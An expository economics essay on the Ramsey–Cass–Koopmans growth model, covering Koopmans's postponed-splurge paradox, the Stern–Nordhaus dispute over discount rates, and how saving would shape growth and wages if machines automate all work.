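Suppose the economy is at the golden rule, with capital earning 1% a year and the population growing at 1%. A million people each give up one small unit of consumption and invest it. After seventy years the fund and the population have both doubled, so two million people can each consume one extra unit. After 140 years, four million can. If everyone counts equally, waiting longer is always better, but a planner who always waits longer never spends the fund. Koopmans later called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

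In Koopmans's model, a best path exists if and only if the discount rate ρ is at least the population growth rate n. A lower discount rate weakens the incentive to wait but doesn't remove it. Koopmans concluded that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He meant that one cannot settle on an ethical principle before asking what the economy can do, because the principle may require an optimum that does not exist.

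The result depends on constant technology, though. With productivity growth, the people who would enjoy the splurge are richer than those who save for it, so they get less from each unit. A steady state with r above n + g, and hence a best path, then requires

ρ + θg > n + g.

In the calibrated economy this holds even at ρ = 0, since θg is 2 × 1.5% = 3% and total growth is 2.5%. The planner can therefore give every person equal weight, and saves 31% of output. With logarithmic utility, productivity growth does not help, because θg and g cancel and ρ again has to be at least as large as n. So whether the planner of a growing economy can give everyone equal weight depends partly on the curvature of utility.

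One participant in the Vatican discussion of Koopmans's paper preferred to keep the ethics and change the model. He argued that economists had adopted infinite horizons for convenience and should give them up if they caused trouble. Koopmans replied that a milder form of the difficulty arises with a finite horizon too. An optimal plan then exists, but it depends on an arbitrary end date. In the population example, a planner with a 140-year horizon would make the payout right at the end, and a planner with a 210-year horizon would postpone it for another seventy years.

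With enough discounting, the choice of end date matters much less. In *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* (1966), a sequel to the 1965 article, Cass proved a "turnpike" theorem for finite planning periods. If the period is long, the best path moves close to the modified golden rule, stays near it for most of the time and leaves it only towards the end, as a driver on a long journey joins a motorway even if it is off the direct route. In the calibrated economy, half of a small initial gap from the modified golden rule closes in about nine years. A planner with a horizon of two centuries would therefore do almost the same in the first few decades as one with an infinite horizon.

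Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, keeps the infinite horizon and equal weights but excludes every path on which consumption ever falls. This rules out a splurge, because consumption would have to fall afterwards, and the best remaining path rises steadily to the golden rule. Shiell describes this as a contract in which early generations save and later ones agree not to consume more than the golden rule allows. The drawback is that more consumption is no longer always better, so a generation would have to decline a one-off windfall even if enjoying it harmed no one.

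### Ranking endless futures

Even when a best path exists, equal treatment makes it hard to compare all the others. Koopmans had shown in 1960, and again with Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson, that no utility function over all infinite consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy some other conditions that seem reasonable. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), Diamond studied how much impatience different sets of conditions imply.

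Treating all years equally conflicts with continuity, the requirement that paths that are identical for a very long time be almost equally good. One unit of utility in the first year and nothing afterwards is better than nothing at all. Under equal treatment, the unit is worth just as much in the tenth year or the thousandth. But the later it comes, the longer the path is identical to one with no utility at all, so continuity implies that the unit is no better than nothing, which is a contradiction. Discounting avoids this because it makes a unit in the distant future worth almost nothing.

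Von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, which compares running totals of utility, avoids it without discounting. Suppose one plan gives 10 units every year, and another gives 11 units a year for ten years and 9.9 thereafter. The second plan is 10 units ahead after ten years but then loses 0.1 units of its lead each year, so the first overtakes it after 110 years. Swapping the utilities of any two years doesn't change the running total once both have passed, so the criterion treats all years equally. In 1967 the mathematician David Gale used a slightly weaker test, under which the best plan may trail another for ever as long as the gap shrinks to zero.

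The criterion cannot rank every pair of plans, but this does not matter for Koopmans's planner, who weights generations equally. Koopmans proved that the total for every path, measured against the golden rule, either converges to a finite number or falls without limit. Every path of the second kind is worse than every path of the first, so the planner can ignore it. But when technology is constant, the criterion does not help a planner who gives each person equal weight, because for every plan there is a better one.

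Economists later proved that complete rankings with equal treatment do exist. But the proofs Shiell cites, by Svensson (1980) and by Fleurbaey and Michel (2003), rely on the axiom of choice or similar devices, which show that a ranking exists without constructing it. Nobody can write such a ranking down, so a planner could not use it.

### When markets follow the planner's path

Cass and Koopmans described a planner, but economists now mostly use their equations to describe markets. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Competitive Equilibrium* presents this as one case of a general connection between planned and competitive economies. Koopmans had already priced consumption at each date on the best path at its discounted marginal utility. He showed that no other path that qualifies for comparison brings in more revenue from consumption at those prices.

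To see how a market reaches the same path, start with competing firms. They rent capital until its rental price equals f′(k), so after depreciation owners earn r = f′(k) − δ. They hire workers until the wage w equals what one more worker produces, f(k) − k f′(k). A household with assets a per member then accumulates

da/dt = w + (r − n)a − c.

All assets in this economy are capital, so a = k. Substituting for w and r turns the household's budget into the planner's capital equation. The household also chooses its consumption growth using the Ramsey formula, with the same r. Lenders will not let it roll over growing debts forever, and it has no reason to accumulate wealth it will never spend, so it satisfies the transversality condition. Because the household's equations and end condition are the same as the planner's, it follows the same path.

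This argument assumes that the economy behaves like one household that lasts forever and cares about its future members exactly as the planner does. If households differ, or die without caring about those who come after them, the market may not follow the planner's path.

There must also be no spillovers. Suppose a firm's investment teaches its competitors something, so capital earns 5% for its owner but 7% for society. With ρ = 2% and θ = 2, households choose consumption growth of (5% − 2%)/2, or 1.5% a year. A planner who counts the benefit to competitors would choose 2.5% and save more at the start. Monopoly power and taxes on capital income also make the return savers receive differ from what capital produces.

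The last assumption is perfect foresight. Households can pick the right initial consumption only if they correctly predict all future wages and returns. Patsuk and Berry (2026), in *Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans and a Central Bank*, think no real person can do this, because the saddle path is infinitely thin and the smallest mistake grows exponentially. They add a central bank that adds capital to the economy or removes it, and show that in some cases it can make the steady state stable without either condition.

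Their criticism applies most strongly to households that choose consumption once and then mechanically apply the growth equation. A household that reconsidered each year how much to consume, given its current capital, would correct a small mistake before it grew. But it would still need to know the right consumption for each level of capital, which again depends on future returns.

Patsuk and Berry also point to an experiment by Vivian Lei and Charles Noussair, who had participants run an economy of this kind in three ways. In one, many people traded capital in a market; in another, single participants acted as the planner; and in the third, groups of five planned together. The market institutions helped the economy converge to the best steady state. People may therefore come close to the model's path through trading, even if they could not work it out alone.

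## Stern against Nordhaus: choosing the discount rate

Cass and Koopmans showed how a planner should save for given values of ρ and θ. Economists have never agreed on those values, and in 2006 and 2007 they argued about them publicly because of climate change. Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for immediate and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, while William Nordhaus of Yale recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates.

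### A growth model with a climate

Nordhaus used the DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy) model. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, refers to its "Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans backbone". Its planner faces the problem that Cass and Koopmans solved, except that production also emits carbon dioxide, which builds up in the air and warms the planet. Warming destroys part of later output, and the planner can spend some output on reducing emissions.

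Reducing emissions is therefore a second way to save. People today give up some consumption, and their descendants get a cooler climate instead of more machines. Because the benefits arrive so late, the discount rate matters far more than it does for an investment in a factory. Damage avoided in ten years is worth about 1.5 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's, and damage avoided in a century is worth 60 times as much.

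### The two discount rates

Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates both fit the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + θg. Each of the middle rows of the table uses Stern's numbers, except for one taken from Nordhaus.

| | ρ | θ | Growth | r | Value today of $1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $61,000 |
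| Stern with Nordhaus's θ | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $67,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $122,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |

Stern's discount rate justifies paying up to $247,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in a century, and Nordhaus's only $4,100. ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their rates, although much of the argument was about it. The rest comes from θg, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) blamed Stern's conclusions on the combination of a near-zero ρ and a particular utility function.

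Nordhaus's numbers varied a little. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* lists a ρ of 1% and a total discount rate of 5% for Nordhaus's 2008 book, which would make the $1 million worth about $6,700.

### Equal weight for later generations

Stern agreed with Ramsey and with the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. Curing a headache is worth as much in one year as in another if the headaches are the same and the people are otherwise alike. Arrow also set out the case, in a paper on discounting, that living later does not seem to be a morally relevant difference between people. He pointed out that rules on nuclear waste already come close to this view, since they require the chance of a leak over the next ten thousand years to be very small. With a ρ of even 1%, harm that far in the future would count for practically nothing.

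Greaves describes two further arguments. In the first, Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and nobody else's well-being would change. It seems better that she live later, since she gains and nobody loses. But a planner with a positive ρ may prefer the earlier, less happy life.

The other argument is that if well-being counts for less the later it comes, past deaths matter absurdly more than present ones. With a ρ of 1%, a death five hundred years ago was about 148 times as bad as a death today. Discounting only the future, and treating the past and present equally, avoids this, but people would then regret choices without having learned anything new. Suppose that on Monday Ben gives each later day 40% of the weight of the day before. He prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he counts both days equally and wishes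 he had chosen the two. Greaves considers this regret less serious than making a plan one knows one will abandon, because Ben can no longer change anything.

### How much sacrifice is too much?

Arrow rejected a ρ of zero because he calculated that, under assumptions that looked plausible, it would require people now living to save over two thirds of their income. Ramsey's undiscounted rule gives about the same saving rate when output is proportional to capital and θ is 1.5.

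Critics of utilitarianism often complain that it would require rich people to give most of their wealth to the poor. Greaves notes that the complaint has more force when applied to saving for future generations, because the people who benefit will be richer than those who save. The sacrifice can still raise total well-being because invested wealth grows.

Koopmans's proof that equal weights can leave a planner with no best plan is another argument for discounting. Greaves reports Dasgupta's answer that any positive ρ, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, makes an endless total of bounded utilities finite. But a ρ that small is not enough in Koopmans's economy with a growing population and constant technology, which needs a ρ at least as high as the population growth rate.

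Arrow also defended discounting as a form of partiality. Ordinary morality allows people to care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and most people in the distant future are strangers. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that this confuses the value of an outcome with the duty to bring it about. Parents may pay for their child's holiday instead of a stranger's medicine without believing that the stranger's health matters less. On this view, a planner should set ρ at zero and separately limit how much anyone has to give up.

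Moral philosophers broadly agree that ρ should be zero. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that they may have neglected reasons like Arrow's, which depend on a person's relationship to those affected. Parfit had objected that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms. I may spend more on my own children because I care more about them, but that does not entitle me to poison someone else's. Partiality therefore supports lower saving better than it supports higher emissions.

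### Dasgupta's criticism of θ

Someone can agree with Stern about ρ and still reject his discount rate. Dasgupta (2006) objected that Stern treated generations equally but showed little concern for equality between rich and poor people by setting θ to 1.

A thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun shows why the choice of θ matters. One person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. A government can take £40,000 from the first to give to the second, but three quarters of it is lost on the way, so they end up with £60,000 and £30,000. The transfer makes things worse overall if θ = 1 and better if θ = 2. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally good has a θ of about 1.2.

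Dasgupta also calculated that, under Stern's values, the present generation should save 97.5% of GDP if investment returns 4% a year, as quoted in a post on the economics website Econlib. This follows from the formula for saving in an economy where output is proportional to capital, (r − ρ)/(θr). With θ = 2 the figure falls to 49%, and with θ = 3 to 32.5%.

However, the 97.5% depends on returns that never diminish. Smith (2010), in *Stern, climate policy and saving rates*, therefore examined saving in the models that economists use for climate policy, beginning with standard neoclassical ones. In an economy with a capital share of 1/3, depreciation of 5% and a constant population, people in the steady state save 33% of output before depreciation with Stern's ρ, θ and growth rate, and 22% with Nordhaus's. Stern's values therefore call for much more saving in such an economy, but far less than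 97.5%. Dasgupta's figure would become relevant again if machines replaced labour and returns stopped diminishing.

Raising θ could favour either more climate action or less. A higher θ means a stronger preference for equality, so if future people will be richer, it implies spending less on them. This is awkward for anyone who wants both more equality and strong climate policy. But even if future people are richer on average, some victims of climate change may be poorer than the people who would pay to prevent it, and a higher θ gives their losses more weight. It also gives more weight to the possibility that warming makes everyone poorer.

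Behavioural evidence mostly suggests a value above 1. Greaves reports estimates between 2 and 4 from people's insurance choices. Stern himself had inferred 1.97 from British taxes in 1973–74, by assuming that the government wanted each taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. The same method gives 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. The tax-based estimates depend on the assumed principle of taxation, and a planner might have good reasons to care more about equality than past governments did.

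### Market returns

Nordhaus thought economists could observe the discount rate in markets and did not need to derive it from ethics. He cited estimates of the real return on capital of around 6%. Even if the return were only 4%, the Ramsey formula with growth of 1.3% would require a ρ of 2.7% at θ = 1, or a θ of 3 at ρ = 0.1%. Stern used θ = 1 and ρ = 0.1%, which together imply a return of only 1.4%.

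The best reason to use market returns is that money spent on the climate could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose a project costs $100,000 today and prevents $1 million of damage in a century. It easily passes Stern's test, because he values the benefit at $247,000 today. But $100,000 invested at 5.5% would grow to $24 million over the same century, far more than the damage.

This shows that the other investment is better than the climate project, but Stern was comparing the project with consuming the $100,000, and it does not show that consuming the money would be better. The other investment also benefits future people only if someone makes it and leaves the money invested for a hundred years. And a market return may overstate what society gains. For example, the return on a coal-fired power station includes its profits but not the harm from its emissions.

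Nordhaus also objected on political grounds, accusing Stern of "Government House utilitarianism", meaning that Stern wanted to impose his own ethics on the world. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called Stern's approach paternalistic. They thought that saving and investment already show how much people are willing to give up for the future. But households' impatience about their own lives does not show how much weight to give later generations, who cannot trade or vote today.

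The dispute is partly about whom a government represents. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of present citizens. Pigou had called government the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". If Pigou was right, market rates cannot settle the value of ρ, though a planner can still use them to see what other investments would earn.

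### Reading ρ as a chance of extinction

Stern's ρ of 0.1% does not mean that he thought later well-being less valuable. It stands for a yearly chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change. If the hazard rate is h, the probability that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht). Setting utility after extinction at zero, expected total utility is

∫ e^(−ht) u(c(t)) dt.

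This is Ramsey's discounted total with h in place of ρ. The planner gives later well-being less weight only because it may never happen.

If the extinction hazard h is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century. At 1.5%, Nordhaus's value for ρ, the chance is only 22%. That would be a very pessimistic estimate of extinction risk, and Nordhaus did not defend his ρ as one. A hazard rate also differs from impatience because people may be able to change it. If a policy makes extinction less likely, an analysis with a fixed h leaves out its main benefit, and the planner has to decide what survival is worth.

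### Expert opinion and official rates

In 2001 Weitzman published a survey of 2,160 economists on the right discount rate. Their answers averaged about 4% but ranged widely. He argued that a planner who is unsure of the rate should calculate a future benefit's present value at each possible rate and average those values, not the rates.

If discount rates of 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely, the average present value of $1 million received in a century is about $125,000, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. The rate is 3.2% over ten years and 1.6% over three hundred. It falls as the horizon lengthens because, at 5.5%, money in the distant future is worth so little today that the 1.4% rate determines nearly the whole average.

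The economist Christian Gollier showed that the result reverses if one instead averages what a dollar invested today would be worth in a century. The rate then rises with time, and the $1 million is worth only about $8,000 today. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists give different reasons for it. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought the right rate was much less certain than economists had assumed.

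In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and three colleagues asked roughly 200 experts about each part of the rate separately. The median ρ was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. The median overall rate was 2%, which more than three quarters of the experts found acceptable. At that rate, $1 million a century from now is worth $135,000 today, which is much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's.

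Governments have mostly chosen higher rates for the near future. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance, the Green Book, used 3.5% for the first thirty years, based on ρ = 1.5%, θ = 1 and growth of 2%. The rate then falls in steps to 1% after three hundred years, which raises the present value of $1 million received in a century from about $30,000 to $49,000. France's 2005 Lebègue report recommended 4% for the first thirty years, with ρ = 0 and θ = 2. In the United States, the Biden administration lowered the main rate for assessing regulations to 2% in November 2023, but in early 2025 the Trump administration restored guidance from 2003 that uses 3% and 7%.

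### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

The British and French discount rates are nearly equal but are justified very differently. The French planner discounts a future euro only because its owner will be richer, while the British planner also gives the owner's well-being less weight. The difference hardly matters over short periods with slow growth, but it matters a great deal when growth is fast.

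Two planners with θ = 1 can both discount consumption at 20% a year, one because she expects very fast growth, though she has no pure time preference, and the other because she is extremely impatient, though she expects only ordinary growth.

| | Fast growth | Impatience |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0 | 18% |
| Growth of consumption | 20% | 2% |
| Discount rate for consumption | 20% | 20% |
| Value today of $1 million in 30 years | $2,500 | $2,500 |
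| Weight on well-being in 30 years | 100% | 0.45% |

In the fast-growing economy, people in thirty years consume about 400 times as much as people today, so an additional dollar adds about 1/400 as much to their well-being. This planner still gives their well-being full weight, so sparing someone a year of severe pain is worth as much in thirty years as it is now. The impatient planner would rather spare one person today than 200 people in thirty years.

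A high discount rate on dollars also does not make all future losses unimportant. At θ = 1, losing 1% of consumption reduces a person's well-being by the same amount however rich they are. In thirty years that 1% is about 400 times as many dollars, which exactly offsets the discounting. At θ = 2, the discount rate for consumption is 40%, so $1 million in thirty years is worth about $6 today, and a 1% loss in thirty years counts only 1/400 as much as a 1% loss today. With growth this fast, the choice between two ordinary values of θ matters more than the whole dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over ρ.

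The growth rate in the formula should be the consumption growth rate of the people who receive the goods. If average consumption grows at 20% a year but some households' consumption stays flat, then at ρ = 0 a dollar that reaches those households in thirty years is worth a dollar today. The formula also works only for projects too small to change growth. A planner choosing between 2% and 20% growth cannot discount the additional output at either path's rate, and has to add up well-being along each path and compare the totals.

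## Saving when machines can do all the work

In the economy that Cass and Koopmans studied, people who save more end up richer, but long-run growth depends only on technology and population. Once machines can do all the work, saving can determine the long-run growth rate too. In *Saving for the Machines*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) modeled the same path of automation under two assumptions about saving. Output grows at 11.7% a year if households choose their saving optimally, and at 2.2% if the saving rate stays at 23%, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), a news report on an excerpt from the paper.

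The 23% differs from the personal saving rate reported in the news, which was 5.4% of disposable income in the United States in 2025. According to EconoTimes, automation in the model raises capital's share of income, and Fernández-Villaverde considers this the main reason saving increases. A simple AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital, produces a similar gap between the two growth rates and shows the source of the gap.

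### Growth and saving in an AK economy

Suppose that output is Y = AK and the population is constant. If a machine costs $1 million and produces $300,000 worth of goods a year, A is 0.30. After depreciation, capital returns r = A − δ. This return does not fall as capital accumulates, so the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + θg, gives a constant growth rate:

**g = (A − δ − ρ)/θ.**

As in the Cass–Koopmans steady state, capital must grow at the same rate as consumption. Each year people therefore replace the δK that wears out and add another gK, out of an output of AK. The share of output they save is

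**s = (g + δ)/A.**

The table uses A = 0.30, δ = 5% and ρ = 2%, so the return after depreciation is 25%. These values are illustrative, not Fernández-Villaverde's.

| | Growth | Saving rate | First-year consumption, if output is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 23% | 93% | 7 |
| θ = 2 | 11.5% | 55% | 45 |
| θ = 4 | 5.75% | 36% | 64 |
| Saving fixed at 23% | 1.9% | 23% | 77 |

With saving fixed at 23%, investment is 0.23 × 0.30, or 6.9% of the capital stock. Replacing worn-out machines uses 5 points of that, which leaves growth of 1.9%. Saving 55% raises investment to 16.5% of the capital stock and growth to 11.5%. The saving rate is 2.4 times as high, but growth is six times as high because depreciation is 5% of the capital stock in both cases.

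The sacrifice is also short. At θ = 2, people begin by consuming 45 instead of 77, but their consumption catches up in under six years. In Ramsey's undiscounted example with a 5% return, catching up takes about 31 years. For a planner with θ = 2 and ρ = 2%, keeping the saving rate at 23% is as bad as following the best path but losing half of consumption every year.

A higher θ lowers both saving and growth because the people who benefit from saving will be much richer than those who save. At 11.5% growth, consumption doubles every six years. A planner with θ = 4 values an additional unit of consumption a sixteenth as much once consumption has doubled, and so prefers slower growth with more consumption now.

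### When θ is too low for a best plan

With θ = 0.5, the formulas give growth of 46% a year and a saving rate of 170%. An economy can't save more than its entire output, and even saving all of it would produce growth of only 25% a year.

Utility is now 2√c, so it grows half as fast as consumption. If people save 30% of output, consumption grows at 4% a year and utility at 2%, which exactly offsets the 2% discount rate. Every future year then adds the same amount to total discounted utility, so the total is infinite. At any higher saving rate, each year adds more than the last. No plan is best, for the same reason as in Ramsey's undiscounted problem with logarithmic utility. A higher saving rate always produces more cumulative utility eventually, but saving everything means never consuming.

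An optimum exists in this economy only if

ρ > (1 − θ)(A − δ).

With θ = 0.5 this requires a ρ above 12.5%, and with ρ = 2% it requires a θ above 0.92. Any positive ρ is enough when θ = 1. When capital returned only 5%, a ρ above 2.5% was enough at θ = 0.5. More productive machines make the condition for a best plan harder to meet, because waiting brings a larger reward.

### Why a larger capital share raises saving

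The AK formula is a special case of a formula that also holds in the Cass–Koopmans steady state. If α is capital's share of income and capital grows at rate g, the saving rate is

s = α (g + δ)/(r + δ).

The fraction is the part of gross capital income that people must reinvest. In the earlier steady-state example, capital earned a third of output and people reinvested 75% of that income, so saving was 25% of output. In the AK economy with θ = 2, capital earns all of output and people reinvest 55% of it. Total saving more than doubles even though people reinvest a smaller part of capital income, entirely because capital's share of output is larger.

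Capital's share of income affects saving in this model because it also measures how slowly returns to capital diminish. A larger share therefore makes it more rewarding to postpone consumption. The effect does not depend on money moving from people who spend to people who save, since the model has only one kind of household, which receives both wages and profits.

If wages and capital income go to different people, saving may rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose owners reinvest 60% of gross capital income and workers save 5% of wages. With a capital share of a third, the national saving rate is about 23%. When capital receives all income, the rate is 60% and the AK economy grows at 13% a year. For saving to stay at 23% of output, owners would have to consume a far larger share of their capital income as automation proceeds.

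### When workers do the saving

Trammell and Korinek treat saving as a separate channel through which automation can slow growth as well as speed it up. Sachs et al. observe that a falling labour share is unlikely to matter much in a model with a single household that lives forever, but can matter a great deal if workers and owners consume different fractions of their income. They model people who live for two periods, working and saving when young and spending their savings when old.

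If output in such an economy is Y = AK + BL, a worker always earns B, however many machines there are. If the young save a third of their wages, capital is BL/3 in every later generation, because wages never rise. Doubling A makes the economy richer once but does not make it keep growing. The same technology gives 11.5% growth with one long-lived household but none here, because the old consume all the profits and the young can save only from wages.

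*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes an economy in which automation lowers wages, which reduces saving and shrinks the capital stock even though interest rates rise. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low.

These two-period models leave out much of the saving in real economies. Companies reinvest profits, and wealthy people leave large estates. Both look more like the saving of Ramsey's long-lived household than the behavior of retired workers running down their savings. But the models do show that a high return on machines leads to fast growth only if whoever receives it reinvests a good part of it.

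### Households that spend all they earn

Some households in Fernández-Villaverde's model live hand to mouth, spending all their income and owning no capital. When machines replace them, they lose their wages and receive no profits. EconoTimes puts their welfare loss at the equivalent of two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption, though this is not a forecast of how much less they will spend in a particular year. Keeping their consumption on its previous trend for a time would cost at most a fifth of GDP.

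Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, thinks workers may need less help than people expect. Labour income is GDP multiplied by labour's share, so it can rise while the share falls. Suppose labour receives 60% of GDP and GDP per person would grow at 2% a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5%, GDP is 34% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. Labour's share can then fall to about 45% before workers as a group lose anything.

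If saving rises and growth reaches 11.7%, GDP after ten years is about two and a half times what it would have been without AI, so labour's share could fall to 24% before workers earned less than they would have without AI. If people save no more than before, growth is 2.2% and labour's share could fall only to 59%. Automation then shifts income away from workers without creating much new income to compensate them.

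Tabarrok's calculation gives the labour share that would leave workers no worse off, and does not predict the actual share. If machines can do all the work, the labour share may fall far below 24%. Workers may also lose income before output rises much, since wages can drop as soon as machines become cheap, while the additional output takes years of investment. With growth of 11.7% a year, replacing all the income that workers would have earned without AI takes 24% of GDP after ten years and about 10% after twenty.

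How a government raises the money also affects growth. In the AK economy with θ = 2, a 20% tax on the return after depreciation raises about 17% of output. It also reduces the return to savers from 25% to 20%, so growth falls from 11.5% to 9%. A tax on consumption at a constant rate would not slow growth, because a household pays the same rate whether it spends now or later. To raise the same amount in the first year, the consumption tax would have to take a little over a third of consumer spending.

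### How strongly people respond to higher returns

The Ramsey formula implies that when the return on saving rises by one percentage point, consumption growth rises by 1/θ points. Economists have tried to estimate θ from how consumption responds to interest rates. Robert Hall, in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), concluded from American data that the response was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might be zero. If the response is 0.1, θ is 10, and the AK economy grows at only 2.3%. Its best saving rate is then 24%, almost the same as the benchmark.

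Most studies have found a larger response. Tomas Havranek and three colleagues collected 2,735 estimates in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (2015) and reported an average of about 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 2. They also found stronger responses in rich countries and in countries where more people own shares. The owners of capital would receive most of the income in an automated economy, so their behaviour is the best guide to saving there. But all these estimates come from ordinary changes in returns, not from a period when capital earned 25% a year.

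A saving rate of 55% would be high but not unheard of, since China saved about half of its national income around 2010. A rate of 93% would be unprecedented. Values of θ close to 1 are therefore hard to combine with full automation, at least in a model meant to describe what people will do.

People may also save less before the machines arrive. The Economist (2025) argued that the desire to save could collapse as people, especially the rich, come to expect vastly higher incomes. Interest rates would then have to rise a great deal to attract the capital needed for investment. Suppose an AK economy has A = 0.15, θ = 2 and the same ρ and δ as before. It saves 60% of output. Then people learn that A will double in ten years. Saving immediately falls to 42%, because they want to enjoy some of their future wealth now. It keeps falling until it reaches 10% just before the machines improve, and then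 jumps to 55%.

This happens whenever θ is above 1. At θ = 1, the news makes no difference to saving in this economy, and below 1 people save more to earn the higher return later. So people with the same preferences can save little while they wait for transformative AI and a great deal once it exists.

Fernández-Villaverde's simulated interest rates reflect the same conflict between wanting to consume early and needing to invest. EconoTimes reports that the ten-year real yield, the return on a ten-year bond after inflation, jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation begins. With θ = 2 and no change in ρ, that 8.5-point increase would correspond to consumption growing about 4.25 percentage points faster over those ten years. The observed yield on American government bonds was 2.77% on 20 October 2026, well below the model's starting value, so the simulated change is more informative than the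 level. It is disputed whether bond yields can show what investors expect from AI.

In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) studied loans by large American banks from 2023 onwards. Among borrowers at the same bank, those in industries that supply the AI buildout increased their credit commitments for investment by about 6% more than the rest, even though the interest rates on their loans rose by 0.4 percentage points more. These data cover only borrowers, so they do not show whether households would save more at higher rates.

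### How productive are the machines?

The growth rate depends even more on A than on saving behaviour, and nobody can measure A for machines that do all human work, because they do not exist yet. With θ = 2 and the other values unchanged:

| A | Best growth rate | Best saving rate | Growth with saving fixed at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4% | 60% | −1.6% |
| 0.30 | 11.5% | 55% | 1.9% |
| 0.60 | 26.5% | 52.5% | 8.8% |

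The best saving rate falls only slightly as machines become more productive, because replacing worn-out machines takes a smaller part of output. The growth rate, however, varies enormously with machine productivity. With saving at 23%, capital grows only if machines produce more than about 22% of their cost each year. Below that, an economy without workers would keep shrinking, while one that still had some labour would stop shrinking once capital became scarce enough.

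Depreciation matters just as much. Computer chips become obsolete much faster than buildings. If δ is 20% instead of 5% and A is still 0.30, the return after depreciation is 10%, growth is 4%, and people have to save 80% of output to achieve that growth.

Risk raises saving when θ is above 1, because people put more aside in case returns are low. If the 25% return varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best saving rate at θ = 2 rises from 55% to about 62%.

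All of these figures also assume that machines have already replaced workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines how an economy might reach that point. It divides human work into tasks of different complexity, with machines taking over increasingly complex ones. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it. The paper's scenarios include full automation within twenty years and within five.

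Wages in their model depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay, while new capital produces more of everything else, which raises the value of what workers still do. Wages can therefore fall well before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than people save to build more machines. A higher saving rate protects wages during the transition but cannot restore them once machines do everything.

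More recent work on the next few years is cautious about growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, present scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, note that only the most extreme of these scenarios reaches double digits. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They leave open what the economy might look like in 2080, so the 11.7% could be a sensible description of an automated economy and still be a poor forecast for the 2030s.

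### Output that becomes infinite in finite time

Growth in an AK economy is fast but steady. If machines become more productive as their number increases, the growth rate keeps rising, which is one of the two things economists mean by explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss the most extreme version, a "singularity" in which growth becomes unbounded in finite time.

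In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive such a singularity from data. In their model, performing a task generates data that makes machines better at that task. Each additional piece of data helps less than the one before, but data never wears out. Firms use a machine for a task when it costs less than a worker. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that workers perform declines ever more slowly in the long run. If households can save and build more machines, output becomes infinite by some finite date.

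The result follows from a feedback between data and capital. More capital means more production and more data, which makes machines more productive, and that pays for more capital. Farboodi and colleagues illustrate this with a fixed saving rate. With output Y = AK, capital grows at

sA − δ.

If A stays constant, so does growth. If A rises with output, even slightly, then growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

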